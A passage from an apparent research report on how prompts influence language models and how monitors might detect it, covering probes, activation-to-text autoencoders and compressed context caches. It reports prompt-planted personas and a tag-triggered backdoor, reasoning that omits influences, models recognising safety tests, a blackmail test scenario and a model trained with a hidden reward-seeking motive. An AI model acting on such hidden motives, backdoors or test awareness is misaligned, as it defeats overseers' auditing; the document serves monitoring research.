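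Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argued that earlier work had shown what transformers can do and assumed that language models do it. The construction by von Oswald and colleagues needs key and query matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero. The matrices in LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, are far less sparse. LLaMA-7B also acquired its in-context learning ability by training on ordinary text, while the regression models were trained on the same kind of problem used to test them.

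The order of the examples in a prompt also affects the model's output. Order makes no difference in batch gradient descent, which averages over the examples. Shen and colleagues put eight examples into ten different orders and found that LLaMA's output probabilities varied more across orders than they did when the model was trained on the examples one at a time. This rules out an exact match with batch gradient descent, though some other step-by-step procedure could be as sensitive to order.

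Training was also less accurate than prompting on most datasets. With eight news articles as examples, training reached 42% accuracy on a topic-classification task, and it needed 512 articles to reach 69%. If prompting worked by the same procedure, it should have done equally badly with eight articles. But Shen and colleagues couldn't test every subset of weights that a hidden training procedure might act on, so they describe the equivalence of prompting and training as an open hypothesis.

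The token patches can be written as steps of gradient descent, but this doesn't settle the question. Dherin and colleagues point out that any series of additions to a matrix can be written this way. Suppose a weight goes from 5 to 7 for whatever reason. If we define the loss as −2 times the weight, its slope is −2, so a gradient descent step of size 1 adds 2 to the weight and reproduces the change. We define a new loss for each later change. Such a loss has no minimum, so it doesn't describe a goal that the model is approaching.

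Goldwaser and colleagues describe their patches as more than "algebraic rearrangements" because they can derive the patches as gradient steps on a loss of this general kind. Given that remark, the derivation adds little evidence. They are more careful in their limitations section, where they write that the equivalence "does not imply that the transformer explicitly executes this exact learning algorithm".

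Small transformers trained on regression can learn to run something like gradient descent, but there is little evidence that pretrained language models do. von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. In the talk *Mechanistic Interpretability of In-Context Learning* (2023), von Oswald hypothesised that next-token prediction itself involves such an internal optimiser, but said his group had studied this only in a toy setting. Behaviour alone may not show which algorithm a model is running, since *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) found that in-context learning resembles both gradient descent and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which looks up the most similar examples.

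### What the equivalence theorem adds

One objection to the theorem is that any change of input can be rewritten as a change of weights. Suppose a machine multiplies its input by 3. Changing the input from 4 to 5 raises the result from 12 to 15, but so does keeping the input at 4 and changing the multiplier to 3.75. This equivalence doesn't mean the machine has learned a new multiplier.

I think the objection is right about the mechanism. The theorem holds for a network with random weights and for a prompt that contains nothing to learn. It also holds for recurrent networks, which are worse at learning from context. When Dherin and colleagues replaced attention with a recurrent layer, the implicit updates stayed erratic as the prompt grew, while the attention model's updates shrank towards zero. Both kinds of network have patches, so a good in-context learner must differ in what its patches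 contain.

The theorem is still useful because the smallest patch is well defined and can be measured. An auditor with the transcript and the weights can remove one paragraph, calculate the patch that would replace it, and see how strongly the paragraph affected a particular token. Dherin and colleagues also suggest that tracking the implicit updates while a model writes might give early warning of hallucinations, but they don't report testing this.

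The formula also connects prompts to two ways of altering a model directly. The first is activation steering, which adds a vector to the activations, as the bias part of the patch does. The second is model editing, in which researchers change what a model states as fact. One well-known editing method does this with a rank-1 change to the MLP weights. Dherin and colleagues suggest that these techniques act on the same mechanism that the model uses to adapt to its context. The resemblance is weak evidence for that, because the smallest matrix change that corrects the result for a single vector always has rank 1 at most. Engineers can still use the formula to build real patches by fitting a matrix to many tokens and adding it to the weights, which makes the change explicit.

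### Other explanations and what a monitor could look for

If language models did train themselves on their prompts, a monitor could look for a temporary model in the activations. Akyürek and colleagues found one because they knew which numbers a regression method has to calculate, but nobody knows the equivalent numbers for a prompt about travel or law.

Other researchers explain in-context learning without weight changes. Some explanations describe a model's parts and others its behaviour, so several can be true at once. One explanation involves induction heads, parts of attention layers that match patterns and copy. If the text contains "Lyon, 150 km" and "Lyon" comes up again, an induction head attends to what followed it the first time and makes the same continuation more likely. A monitor with access to the attention scores could check which earlier tokens the model is copying from.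 This would work well for a repeated name or format, but less well for a rule that the examples follow without stating. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that induction heads may be a special case of learning by gradient descent.

Another explanation is that the model condenses the examples into a vector that represents the task. Dherin and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers extracted such "task vectors" or "function vectors" and used them in place of the examples. A monitor could compare a model's activations with a library of known vectors, and might detect a task such as "use kilometres" even if the prompt never states it. The monitor would need access to the activations, and it could miss any task that isn't in the library.

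A third explanation is that the model saw many kinds of text in training and uses the prompt to infer which kind it is continuing. If the prompt contains forty sample answers in kilometres, for example, the writer very likely uses kilometres. On this view, the examples mostly select an ability that the model already has. In one experiment cited by Dherin and colleagues, replacing the examples' labels with random ones reduced performance surprisingly little. Later work found that larger models do learn from switched labels, so selection can't be the full explanation. A monitor therefore needs to consider which outputs the whole prompt makes likely, as well as what it explicitly requests.

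Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned this idea into a formula that predicts behaviour. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, another open model from Meta, up to 128 questions with answers in the style of a particular persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. They then measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in the same way. In some runs they also steered the activations towards or away from the persona. Their formula is

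log-odds = b + γN^(1−α) + am

The log-odds are zero when both answers are equally likely. The term b is the model's initial leaning, N is the number of examples, and m is the strength of the steering. The numbers γ, α and a are fitted to the model's behaviour. Because α is above zero, each new example adds less than the one before.

For example, suppose that b is −6 and that N examples add √N to the log-odds. After 16 examples the log-odds are −2, and the model gives the persona's answer about 12% of the time. The probability is 50% after 36 examples and 88% after 64. Behaviour changes slowly at first and then quickly, even if the examples are all alike. If steering adds 2 to the log-odds, the probability reaches 50% after 16 examples instead of 36.

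Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula at some steering strengths and predicted the results at others. Predicted and actual probabilities correlated at 0.98 on average, and predicted and actual crossover points, where both answers are equally likely, correlated at 0.97. The results are limited to choices between two kinds of behaviour, to fairly small models, and to averages over many prompts. In at least one other model, steering had no clear effect.

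A monitor could use such a formula to estimate how many more examples would bring a model to its crossover point, if someone had already measured the behaviour on that model. Reading the examples one at a time would give no such warning, because the thirty-sixth looks just like the sixteenth. The monitor would also need information about any steering. In the case above, the same prompt, with 16 examples, produces the persona's answer 12% of the time without steering and 50% with it.

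## What a person reading the prompt can miss

A person can read every word a model received in a log and still not know how those words will affect the model's other answers. Some of the best evidence for this comes from prompts in which every example looks harmless.

### Harmless facts that change a persona

In early 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues studied "weird generalisation", in which narrow examples change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Other researchers had produced it by fine-tuning, or further training a finished model on the examples. Berczi and colleagues instead put the examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. They gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B up to 32 questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life, written in the first person. One answer gave the speaker's birthplace as Austria, near the German border, and others described favourite music and daily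 habits, but none expressed a political or moral view.

The researchers then asked ten more questions. Five were about biographical details, such as the speaker's name and year of birth. The other five came from tests for emergent misalignment, a related effect in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing bad code, leads to harmful behaviour in general. One was what the model would do as ruler of the world. For each number of facts, the model answered every question 20 times in separate conversations. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged whether the biographical answers matched Hitler and scored the other answers from 0 to 100 for alignment, with harmful views scoring low.

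With about six facts, half of the biographical answers matched Hitler, and with 15 facts nearly all of them did. The share of matching answers rose along an S-shaped curve, as Bigelow and colleagues' formula predicts. The average alignment score fell from about 92 to about 53 after about ten facts, and to between 20 and 30 after 32 facts. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 took on the persona in about 90% of answers, but its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80.

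These alignment scores depend on five questions and one judge. The change was broad, but its measured size depends on the questions asked. On a wider set of 38 questions, Llama's average fell only from about 91 to about 74, because the persona made little difference to its answers to many of them, especially those about AI and society.

Some other sets of examples had no effect at all:

| Examples in the prompt | Result |
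|---|---|
| Facts about Hitler | Llama: half of answers match after about 6 facts, nearly all after 15. GPT-4.1: levels off at about 90% |
| The Terminator in 1984, a killer in the film | Llama: about 30% evil answers after 32 examples. GPT-4.1: about 44% after one example, later 70–79% |
| The Terminator in 1995, a protector | 2–8% evil answers from both models |
| US presidents | 40–60% of answers related to the president after 32 examples |
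| German cities, Israeli dishes, bird names | Almost no change after up to 90 examples |

The last three sets came from the original work on fine-tuning, so examples that change a model through training may do nothing in a prompt. Berczi and colleagues suspect that a prompt can bring out a persona only if the training text describes it widely and consistently. This explanation fits the results, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

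A reader who knows some history might well recognise Hitler from 15 such facts. A filter that checks one example at a time would probably let them all through. Even a reader who recognised him couldn't tell from the text that answers about gender roles would change too, or how many facts it would take to change a particular model's answers. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, took more of the same facts to change than Llama did.

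Deleting one example and rerunning the prompt may not reveal the influence either. In the earlier illustration of Bigelow and colleagues' formula, a model gives the persona's answer 50% of the time after 36 examples, and would still give it 48% of the time after 35. An auditor who deleted the examples one at a time, restoring each before deleting the next, could conclude that none of them mattered.

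### When ordinary answers strengthen a persona

Berczi and colleagues also mixed the facts about Hitler with an equal number of ordinary assistant answers, such as "As an AI, I don't have a birthplace". They put formatting tags around only the Hitler facts. When a later question had the same tags, almost all answers matched Hitler. Without the tags, the model stayed closer to its usual behaviour. Moving the tags to the ordinary answers reversed the pattern.

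The prompt had therefore created a backdoor, a hidden switch that turns on a different behaviour, without changing the weights. Someone who read this prompt and then tested the model with a few plain questions might think the ordinary answers had cancelled out the others.

The same text can also have different effects on different versions of a model. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 facts about Hitler and then put ordinary assistant answers in its prompt. After two passes through the training data, the model identified as Hitler 71% of the time, and the ordinary answers restored 68% of the lost alignment. After five passes, it identified as Hitler 99% of the time, and the ordinary answers restored only 14%.

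After one or two passes, the first four to eight ordinary answers made the persona more common. The researchers think the question-and-answer format resembled the training data and triggered the persona before the content could counteract it. A person reading the prompt would have seen only reassuring answers.

Another version of GPT-4.1 had learned to show the persona only when a question had the tags, and with the tags it did so 60% of the time. Adding ordinary answers with the tags to the prompt reduced this rate to zero, while adding them without the tags raised it to 72%. A reader can't predict any of this without knowing how the model was trained.

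### Whether written reasoning mentions the influence

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If this reasoning mentioned everything in the prompt that influenced the answer, a monitor could read it to find influences it had missed in the prompt. To test whether it does, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint, keep the cases where the hint changes the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

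Duzan and Stickland (2026) found in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* that written reasoning often leaves out the influence of incidental details in the context, as opposed to instructions.

Duzan and Stickland cite two earlier studies of this problem, both from 2023. Turpin and colleagues found that demographic details and the order of the answer options influenced models' answers without appearing in the written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues found that the faithfulness of written reasoning varies by task and often declines as models become more capable.

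Those models were not trained to reason at length before answering, but more recent studies cover models that were. Chua and Evans (2025) compared the two kinds of model on questions with planted hints. Arcuschin and colleagues found unfaithful reasoning in hard mathematics and in pairs of contradictory yes-or-no answers (2025), and unmentioned biases in decision tasks (2026). Betley and colleagues (2026) found that a model's own values can covertly bias its answers, in which case the prompt contains no hint for a reader to find.

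Duzan and Stickland also cite more encouraging results, including a broad set of tests by Guan and colleagues (2025), in which leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, and experiments in which models with a secret task often revealed it in their reasoning. One likely reason is that a secret task takes planning. Earlier work suggests that written reasoning is more faithful when a model needs it to reach its answer. A model doesn't need to plan to pick up a tone or a preference from forty examples, so the influence may never appear in the reasoning.

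Written reasoning may also become less useful for monitoring. Jack Lindsey, an Anthropic researcher who studies what happens inside models, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

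### Probes and persona vectors

A linear probe is one of the simplest tools for reading activations. It multiplies each entry of an activation vector by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. Researchers find the weights and the constant by training the probe on labelled examples. Suppose a probe for true statements has the weights (2, −1) and the constant −1. The activation (2, 1) gives 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, which converts to a probability of 88%. The activation (0.5, 1) gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which converts to 27%.

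Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained such a probe on 800 true and 800 false statements to test whether a model that speaks as Charles Darwin also represents Darwin's mistakes as true. For each of 15 historical personas, they compared false statements the person would have believed with false statements on the same topics that the person would have rejected. For Darwin, the first group included the claim that light travels through an invisible "aether".

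They created personas in several ways, including first-person biographical facts like those used by Berczi and colleagues. With 32 facts in the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B's probe scores for the believed statements rose by 0.46 relative to the rejected ones. A system prompt describing the persona produced a rise of 0.86. Neutral facts of the same length didn't reproduce the effect, and neither did facts from several people, so the model was responding to a coherent person and not just to extra text.

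The effect was still small compared with the difference between false and true statements. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that prompts and in-context facts change what a model says but have little effect on what it represents as true. Some fine-tuning has a larger effect on what a model represents as true. In a version of Llama trained to be broadly misaligned, the scores of false statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities moved 28% of the way from the average for false statements to the average for true ones.

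A truth probe would therefore give little warning of a persona that came from the prompt. It could help an auditor interpret the persona, since a model is more likely to be playing a role if it asserts something the probe classifies as false. Even this use is uncertain, because the probe may be measuring something merely related to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

Similarly, a persona vector can be used to measure a character trait, such as flattery. Researchers average a model's activations when it shows the trait and when it doesn't, then subtract the second average from the first. The dot product of this vector with a new activation gives a score for the trait. A monitor could calculate this score before the model writes its first word. Berczi and colleagues plan to test whether a "Hitler direction" in the activations tracks how strongly a model has adopted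 a Hitler persona.

Probes and persona vectors need very little computation, so a monitor can apply them to every token, but someone has to decide in advance what to look for. The J++ lens is less restricted. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe it as a single linear map at each layer that reads out the concepts represented there. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions did, though they present the work as preliminary.

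### Translating activations into text

Other tools produce answers in sentences. In LatentQA, Pan and colleagues record activations from a later part of a conversation that begins with a known instruction, then train a language model to answer questions about those activations. For the travel assistant, the question might be "Which units will the assistant use?", and the researchers would know the answer is kilometres because they wrote the instruction. Later researchers call such models activation oracles and first train them to reproduce text from activations, which improves their answers. The method needs training examples for which researchers already know what the activations contain.

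Natural language autoencoders don't require known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them at Anthropic from copies of the model they wanted to study. One copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a description. Another, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation. The training repeats these steps:

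1. The original model reads a text. The researchers record one token's activation from a layer in the middle or later part of the model.
2. The verbaliser gets a fixed prompt with the activation inserted in place of one token. It writes four or five short passages, using fewer than 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor reads only this description and produces an activation.
4. The training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the squared difference between the two activations. It also rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a small difference.

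At first, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, because it had never received an activation in place of a token. The researchers therefore started by training both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the texts. The summaries also taught the verbaliser to write readable prose, which the reward doesn't require. Some early runs without this step ended in garbled text even though the reconstructions kept improving.

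Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure accuracy as the share of the variation in activations that the reconstructor recovers. Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. For example, if guessing the average gives a squared error of 10 and the reconstruction gives 3, the score is 0.7. Scores were 0.3 to 0.4 with the summaries alone and rose to 0.6 to 0.8 with the full training.

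A description could score well without being true if the two copies had developed a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information appears to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The researchers also tried questions with known answers. On one classification test, accuracy with the verbaliser for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86% during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model with the original text would probably score highly on all of these tests, so the tests show that the descriptions improved, but not that reading them is better than reading the prompt.

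The descriptions contain many false details. One description included the false claim that a text mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". The text was about Korean historical records but never named that source. The descriptions were right about general themes more often than about names and quotations. False claims about the text stayed about as common throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

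Anthropic has used the tool to look for signs that a model recognises a safety test without saying so. In one test, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail him and never mentioned a test, but the tool's descriptions included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

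Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions showed signs of such awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test. The figure was 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, and less than 1% for real conversations that users had agreed to let Anthropic train on.

These percentages are useful for comparing tests, but not as absolute rates. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response if any token's description showed awareness. If 1% of a response's tokens give such a description, a sample of 50 will include at least one about 40% of the time, and a sample of ten about 10% of the time. In the blackmail test, awareness appeared less often in the sampled descriptions than in the model's written reasoning, apparently because the sample often missed the few relevant sentences.

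### Telling a reading from a guess

Suppose the travel company's prompt has forty sample answers in kilometres, and a verbaliser describes an activation with "expects metric units". The activation may represent that preference, or the verbaliser may have recovered a few of the distances from the activation and inferred the preference from them, as a person reading them would. The second explanation is possible because Nikolaou and colleagues showed that activations contain enough information to recover the prompt.

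An auditor can start by giving another language model the text without the activations and asking it for the same kind of description. If that description also mentions metric units, the verbaliser has added little evidence. The comparison is more useful when the text suggests a different explanation from the verbaliser's.

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages, and one such prompt, which mentioned vodka, got a reply in Russian. Descriptions of the model's activations referred to Russian well before the word "vodka", which a person reading the prompt might have blamed for the switch, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions kept mentioning the language the model would switch to and almost never mentioned other foreign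 languages. This led the researchers to suspect a fault in the training data, where they found English translations of foreign prompts paired with replies in the original language.

Activation oracles are more likely to guess than verbalisers. Unlike verbalisers, they are asked a question, which can suggest the answer the auditor expects. An oracle asked whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker may say yes because it sounds plausible. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10%. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

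Auditors can check some of a description against the text. If it quotes a sentence that isn't there, the quotation is false, though the theme may still be right. Claims that appear at several nearby tokens are more likely to be true than those that appear once. Auditors can also delete a claim and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. On average, deleting a true claim worsens it more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to judge individual claims. These findings all concern claims about the text. Nobody can check claims about the model's reasoning this way, so it isn't clear how often those are false.

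A stronger test keeps the prompt the same and changes the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a steering vector from the difference between a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a matching prompt without that statement. Adding the vector to the model's activations made the tool describe test awareness more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. This also happened on tests where the model never wrote about being tested. A tool that relied only on the prompt would have given similar results each time.

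Auditors can also test a description by editing it and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. In one experiment, a hidden system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations at one token of the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, while adding a random vector had less effect. This is good evidence that the description identified something the model was using, although the original behaviour was fragile and didn't recur when they tried the prompt on Anthropic's public service.

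The hardest test is to find something that isn't in the prompt. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive to do whatever it expected an automated grader to reward, such as adding chocolate to recipes. An automated auditor questioned the model and tried to find the motive behind its odd habits. According to Anthropic, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. Neither figure includes runs where the auditor could search the training data.

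The verbaliser in this test started as a copy of the altered model, so it had the motive in its own weights. Some of its descriptions may have come from those weights and not from the activations. An auditor could check by giving it activations from an unaltered Claude Haiku 3.5. If it still described the hidden motive, that description would not have come from the activations.

What a verbaliser reveals also depends on the layer it reads. The output of autoencoders trained just before the middle of the model mentioned the grader's biases as a general motive, while the output of those trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular habits. Finding no sign of a hidden influence at one layer therefore doesn't rule it out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suspect that some information, such as the trigger for a backdoor, can't be put into words. If so, a verbaliser might describe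 the persona in the experiment by Berczi and colleagues but miss the tags that turn it on.

### Activation readers in use

The computation these tools need limits where a monitor can use them. A verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token in a 10,000-token conversation would take about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer conversations. Training also takes a lot of computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the main stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. A company could run probes on every token and use a verbaliser only on the parts the probes flag, but it would then miss anything the probes weren't trained to detect.

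Dherin and colleagues suggest that their untested idea of tracking the implicit weight updates might also give early warning of mode collapse, in which a model's outputs lose their variety. A person would still need another tool to find out what the model took from its context.

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey reports that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

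## Context stored as caches and compressed vectors

Some systems save the numbers a model computed from a prompt and discard the prompt itself, so an auditor can't reread it. The model's weights don't change. The simplest example is a saved KV cache. Other systems compress the cache, and the compressed version may keep a text's effect on the model while losing most of its words.

### What a KV cache holds

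Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, and each layer stores eight keys and eight values for every token. Each key or value is a vector of 128 two-byte numbers. Each layer therefore uses 2 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 4,096 bytes per token, as *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) confirms, and all 80 layers together use about 328,000 bytes per token. For 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, the cache takes up 41.9 GB, according to *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026). The text itself would take up about half a megabyte.

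Kfir and Kfir (2026), in *KV-LTM*, proposed saving such caches for months as the memory of a personal assistant. The system would store the text and the cache of every past conversation. To answer a question, it would load each cache and add the question at the end. They estimate that a year of caches for a user who exchanges 30,000 tokens a day would take 0.34 to 3.6 terabytes, depending on the model, compared with 49 MB for the text. They haven't yet tested how good the answers would be.

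Kfir and Kfir also worked out when loading a cache is equivalent to reading the text again. The text before the new question, the weights, the position numbering and the attention settings must all be the same. The result is then identical apart from rounding. A cache made with one version of a model is useless for the next, so they treat the text as the permanent record and the cache as a way to save time.

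Servers can't reuse a cache as often because prompts must begin identically to share one. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Memory as a Cache*, cite a study of one production system in which reuse covered only 8% of requests and 18% of prompt tokens. If the travel assistant retrieves the same hotel page in two conversations, for example, the page's entries differ because the text before it differs. Some systems reuse the entries anyway and correct part of the error. Wang and Liu cite independent tests in which this shortcut scored 7 to 18 points lower than full processing. A transcript doesn't show whether the server used the shortcut, so replaying it could produce a different internal state from the one that led to the original answer.

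### Deleting a passage from the cache

Suppose a prompt starts with the tokens "kilometres" and "Lyon", and someone deletes the cache entries for "kilometres" before the model processes the third token, "far". For simplicity, let a single number show how strongly each token's vector represents kilometres. It starts at 1 for "kilometres" and 0 for the other two. The model has two layers, and in each layer attention averages the numbers of the current token and all earlier ones.

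In the first layer, "Lyon" averages 1 and 0 and gets 0.5. Its entry in the second layer's cache is computed from this 0.5, and deleting the entries for "kilometres" doesn't change that entry. When "far" arrives, it gets 0 in the first layer because only zeros are left there. In the second layer, it averages the 0.5 from "Lyon" with its own 0 and gets 0.25. The result would have been 0.61 if "kilometres" were still in the cache, and 0 if the prompt had never contained "kilometres".

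Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *KVEraser* that the only exact remedy is to recompute every token after the deleted passage. This is slow when a short passage near the start of a long context turns out to be false or malicious. In their tests, deleting only the passage's own entries sometimes failed completely. They also cite evidence that telling the model to ignore the passage is unreliable.

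Li and colleagues instead trained a LoRA adapter to write replacement entries for the deleted passage. The entries for later tokens still carry traces of the passage, and the replacements are meant to cancel their effect. On controlled tests with 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model then behaved almost as if the cache had been recomputed. Over that range, the method's running time rose by about 30%, while the time for full recomputation rose more than seventeenfold. However, because the traces remain, they might still affect the model's answer to a question unlike those in the adapter's training. The edited cache also doesn't correspond to any text, so an auditor who replayed the conversation without the deleted passage would get a different state.

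Wang and Liu changed the architecture to make exact deletion easy. Their model splits a context into blocks and encodes each one separately. It combines information from different blocks only when it generates text, so deleting a block's entries leaves exactly the state that would exist without that block. In tests with up to 1.5 billion parameters, their models predicted text about as well as similar transformers that use an older method of encoding positions, but 7% to 9% worse than transformers that use the current standard method.

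### Gist tokens

Gist tokens are extra tokens that take the place of a prompt. Mu, Li and Goodman (*Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, 2023) put one after each instruction in a model's training data and blocked all later tokens from attending to the instruction. The model could follow the instruction only by storing what it needed in the gist token's keys and values. After this training, it could compress new instructions without further changes to its weights. The system then saves the gist token's keys and values and discards the instruction.

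Gisting compressed instructions of about 26 tokens into one. Three people compared the resulting answers to 100 instructions with those of a model that could see the full text. They preferred the gist version 52% of the time for LLaMA-7B and 41% for FLAN-T5-XXL, where 50% would mean equal quality. But the model sometimes lost exact wording. When one instruction listed "Arts & Culture" among the allowed categories, it answered "Culture".

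"Compression" here means smaller than a full cache, not smaller than the text. One token in LLaMA-7B's cache takes about 1 MB at the precision Mu and colleagues used, while a 26-token instruction takes little more than 100 bytes as text. Discarding the text therefore saves almost no storage.

The method works less well on long texts. *Long Context In-Context Compression by Getting to the Gist of Gisting* (2025) found that a small Google model kept its accuracy on short instructions at a compression ratio of 10 but made many more errors on longer contexts. The model did noticeably worse even with as many gist tokens as ordinary ones, so part of the problem is that it doesn't learn to copy information into the gist tokens.

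In *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) got better results by spreading gist tokens through the text. With one gist token for every four ordinary ones, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 40.3 on questions about long documents, compared with 41.6 for the uncompressed model. On tests of exact recall, its score fell from 93.9 to 40.6. With one gist token for every eight ordinary ones, it recalled 51% of planted words that fitted the topic of the text but only 36% of those that didn't. Compression is therefore more likely to lose an odd detail, which might be what an auditor is looking for.

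Deng and colleagues also trained a second language model to recover the original text from the gist tokens. It got 77% of the tokens right at a compression ratio of four, 40% at eight and 10% at 32. Longer training might have improved these results. But at a ratio of eight, the compressed model still learned from long lists of examples at least as well as the uncompressed one, scoring 68.1 against 62.3. If the travel company compressed its forty sample answers this way, the model might well keep using kilometres even though nobody could recover most of the samples.

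### Cartridges

A cartridge is a small KV cache that someone trains to stand in for a document. Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, make one in three steps:

1. They set up a cache with room for far fewer tokens than the document has, and fill it with the entries for the document's opening tokens.
2. The model reads the document in chunks and makes up questions and answers about each chunk.
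3. Training adjusts the keys and values in the cache until the model predicts the same answers with the cartridge as it did with the chunk in its context. The weights stay fixed.

This is context distillation, with the result stored in a cache instead of an adapter. Across several tests, cartridges matched the full document while using 38.6 times less memory. Making one for an 8-billion-parameter model took about half an hour on eight high-end processors. Eyuboglu and colleagues also tried storing the document in a LoRA adapter. Enlarging the adapter lowered the model's accuracy on unrelated general-knowledge questions from 54.7% to 45.3%, while enlarging the cartridge lowered it only to 54.3%.

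At Amazon, Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026), in *Cartridges at Scale*, made a cartridge for each document in several large collections and measured how well an 8-billion-parameter model answered questions about them:

| Documents | No document | Full text | Cartridge, 2× smaller | 10× smaller | 100× smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical support notes | 21.1 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 75.2 | 74.7 |
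| Stories and articles | 43.6 | 82.5 | 78.6 | 77.6 | 76.4 |
| Patient records | 37.5 | 87.4 | 81.1 | 80.1 | 77.3 |
| Financial reports with tables | 2.9 | 66.8 | 62.7 | 50.7 | 23.0 |

What a cartridge retains depends partly on the questions used to train it. Hardalov and colleagues found that the original method's questions were mostly about a report's commentary and neglected the numbers in its tables. They improved the questions, but the results in the table show that numbers are still hard to compress.

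Cartridges can also interfere with each other. Eyuboglu and colleagues combined them successfully in pairs, but when Hardalov and colleagues loaded 20 separately trained cartridges together, accuracy on patient records fell from 73.6% to 26.0%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Training the cartridges together raised accuracy to 77.8%, but it also made the values in each cartridge depend on the other cartridges' documents as well as its own. Even so, the other cartridges seem to contain little of a patient's record, because the model answered only 27% to 31% of questions about a patient correctly when that patient's cartridge was missing.

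Hardalov and colleagues warn that sensitive information in a cartridge may be "difficult to audit or redact". The algorithm that Nikolaou and colleagues used to recover prompts wouldn't help, because training has moved a cartridge's vectors away from any that text would produce.

### States of fixed size

Recurrent networks, state-space models and linear-attention models update a fixed-size state with each new token, so the compression ratio rises with the length of the text.

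These models lose information in two ways. Many shrink the old state a little at each step to make room for new tokens. If a model multiplies the state by 0.99 each time, a token's contribution falls to 37% after 100 more tokens and to 0.004% after 1,000. Tokens with similar keys also get mixed up. In the earlier example of linear attention, the key (1, 0) had the value (2, 0), but the query (1, 0) returned (2, 1) because the other token's key overlapped with (1, 0). If keys have 128 entries, a linear-attention matrix can keep at most 128 values completely separate.

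Eyuboglu and colleagues note that models with a constant-size memory, including newer designs that update it with steps like gradient descent, don't match ordinary attention on tasks that require a lot of recall. Deng and colleagues tested a transformer that passed its gist tokens' final activations from one segment to the next, as a recurrent network would. At a compression ratio of four, it scored only 11.2 on exact recall. But a similar version that kept a KV cache scored just 14.2, so the recurrent design wasn't the main reason for the low score.

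Many recent models combine the two kinds of layer. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, has three layers with a fixed-size state for every layer with ordinary attention. As *Minima-KV* (2026) explains, only 16 of the model's 64 layers add to the KV cache as the text gets longer. Together, those 16 layers need 65,536 bytes per token, a quarter of what 64 such layers would need. A saved session of this model must therefore include both the cache and the fixed-size state.

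### Encrypted conversation state

OpenAI's compaction replaces earlier conversation with an encrypted item. The server can do this automatically when the conversation passes a token limit that the developer sets (200,000 in OpenAI's sample code).

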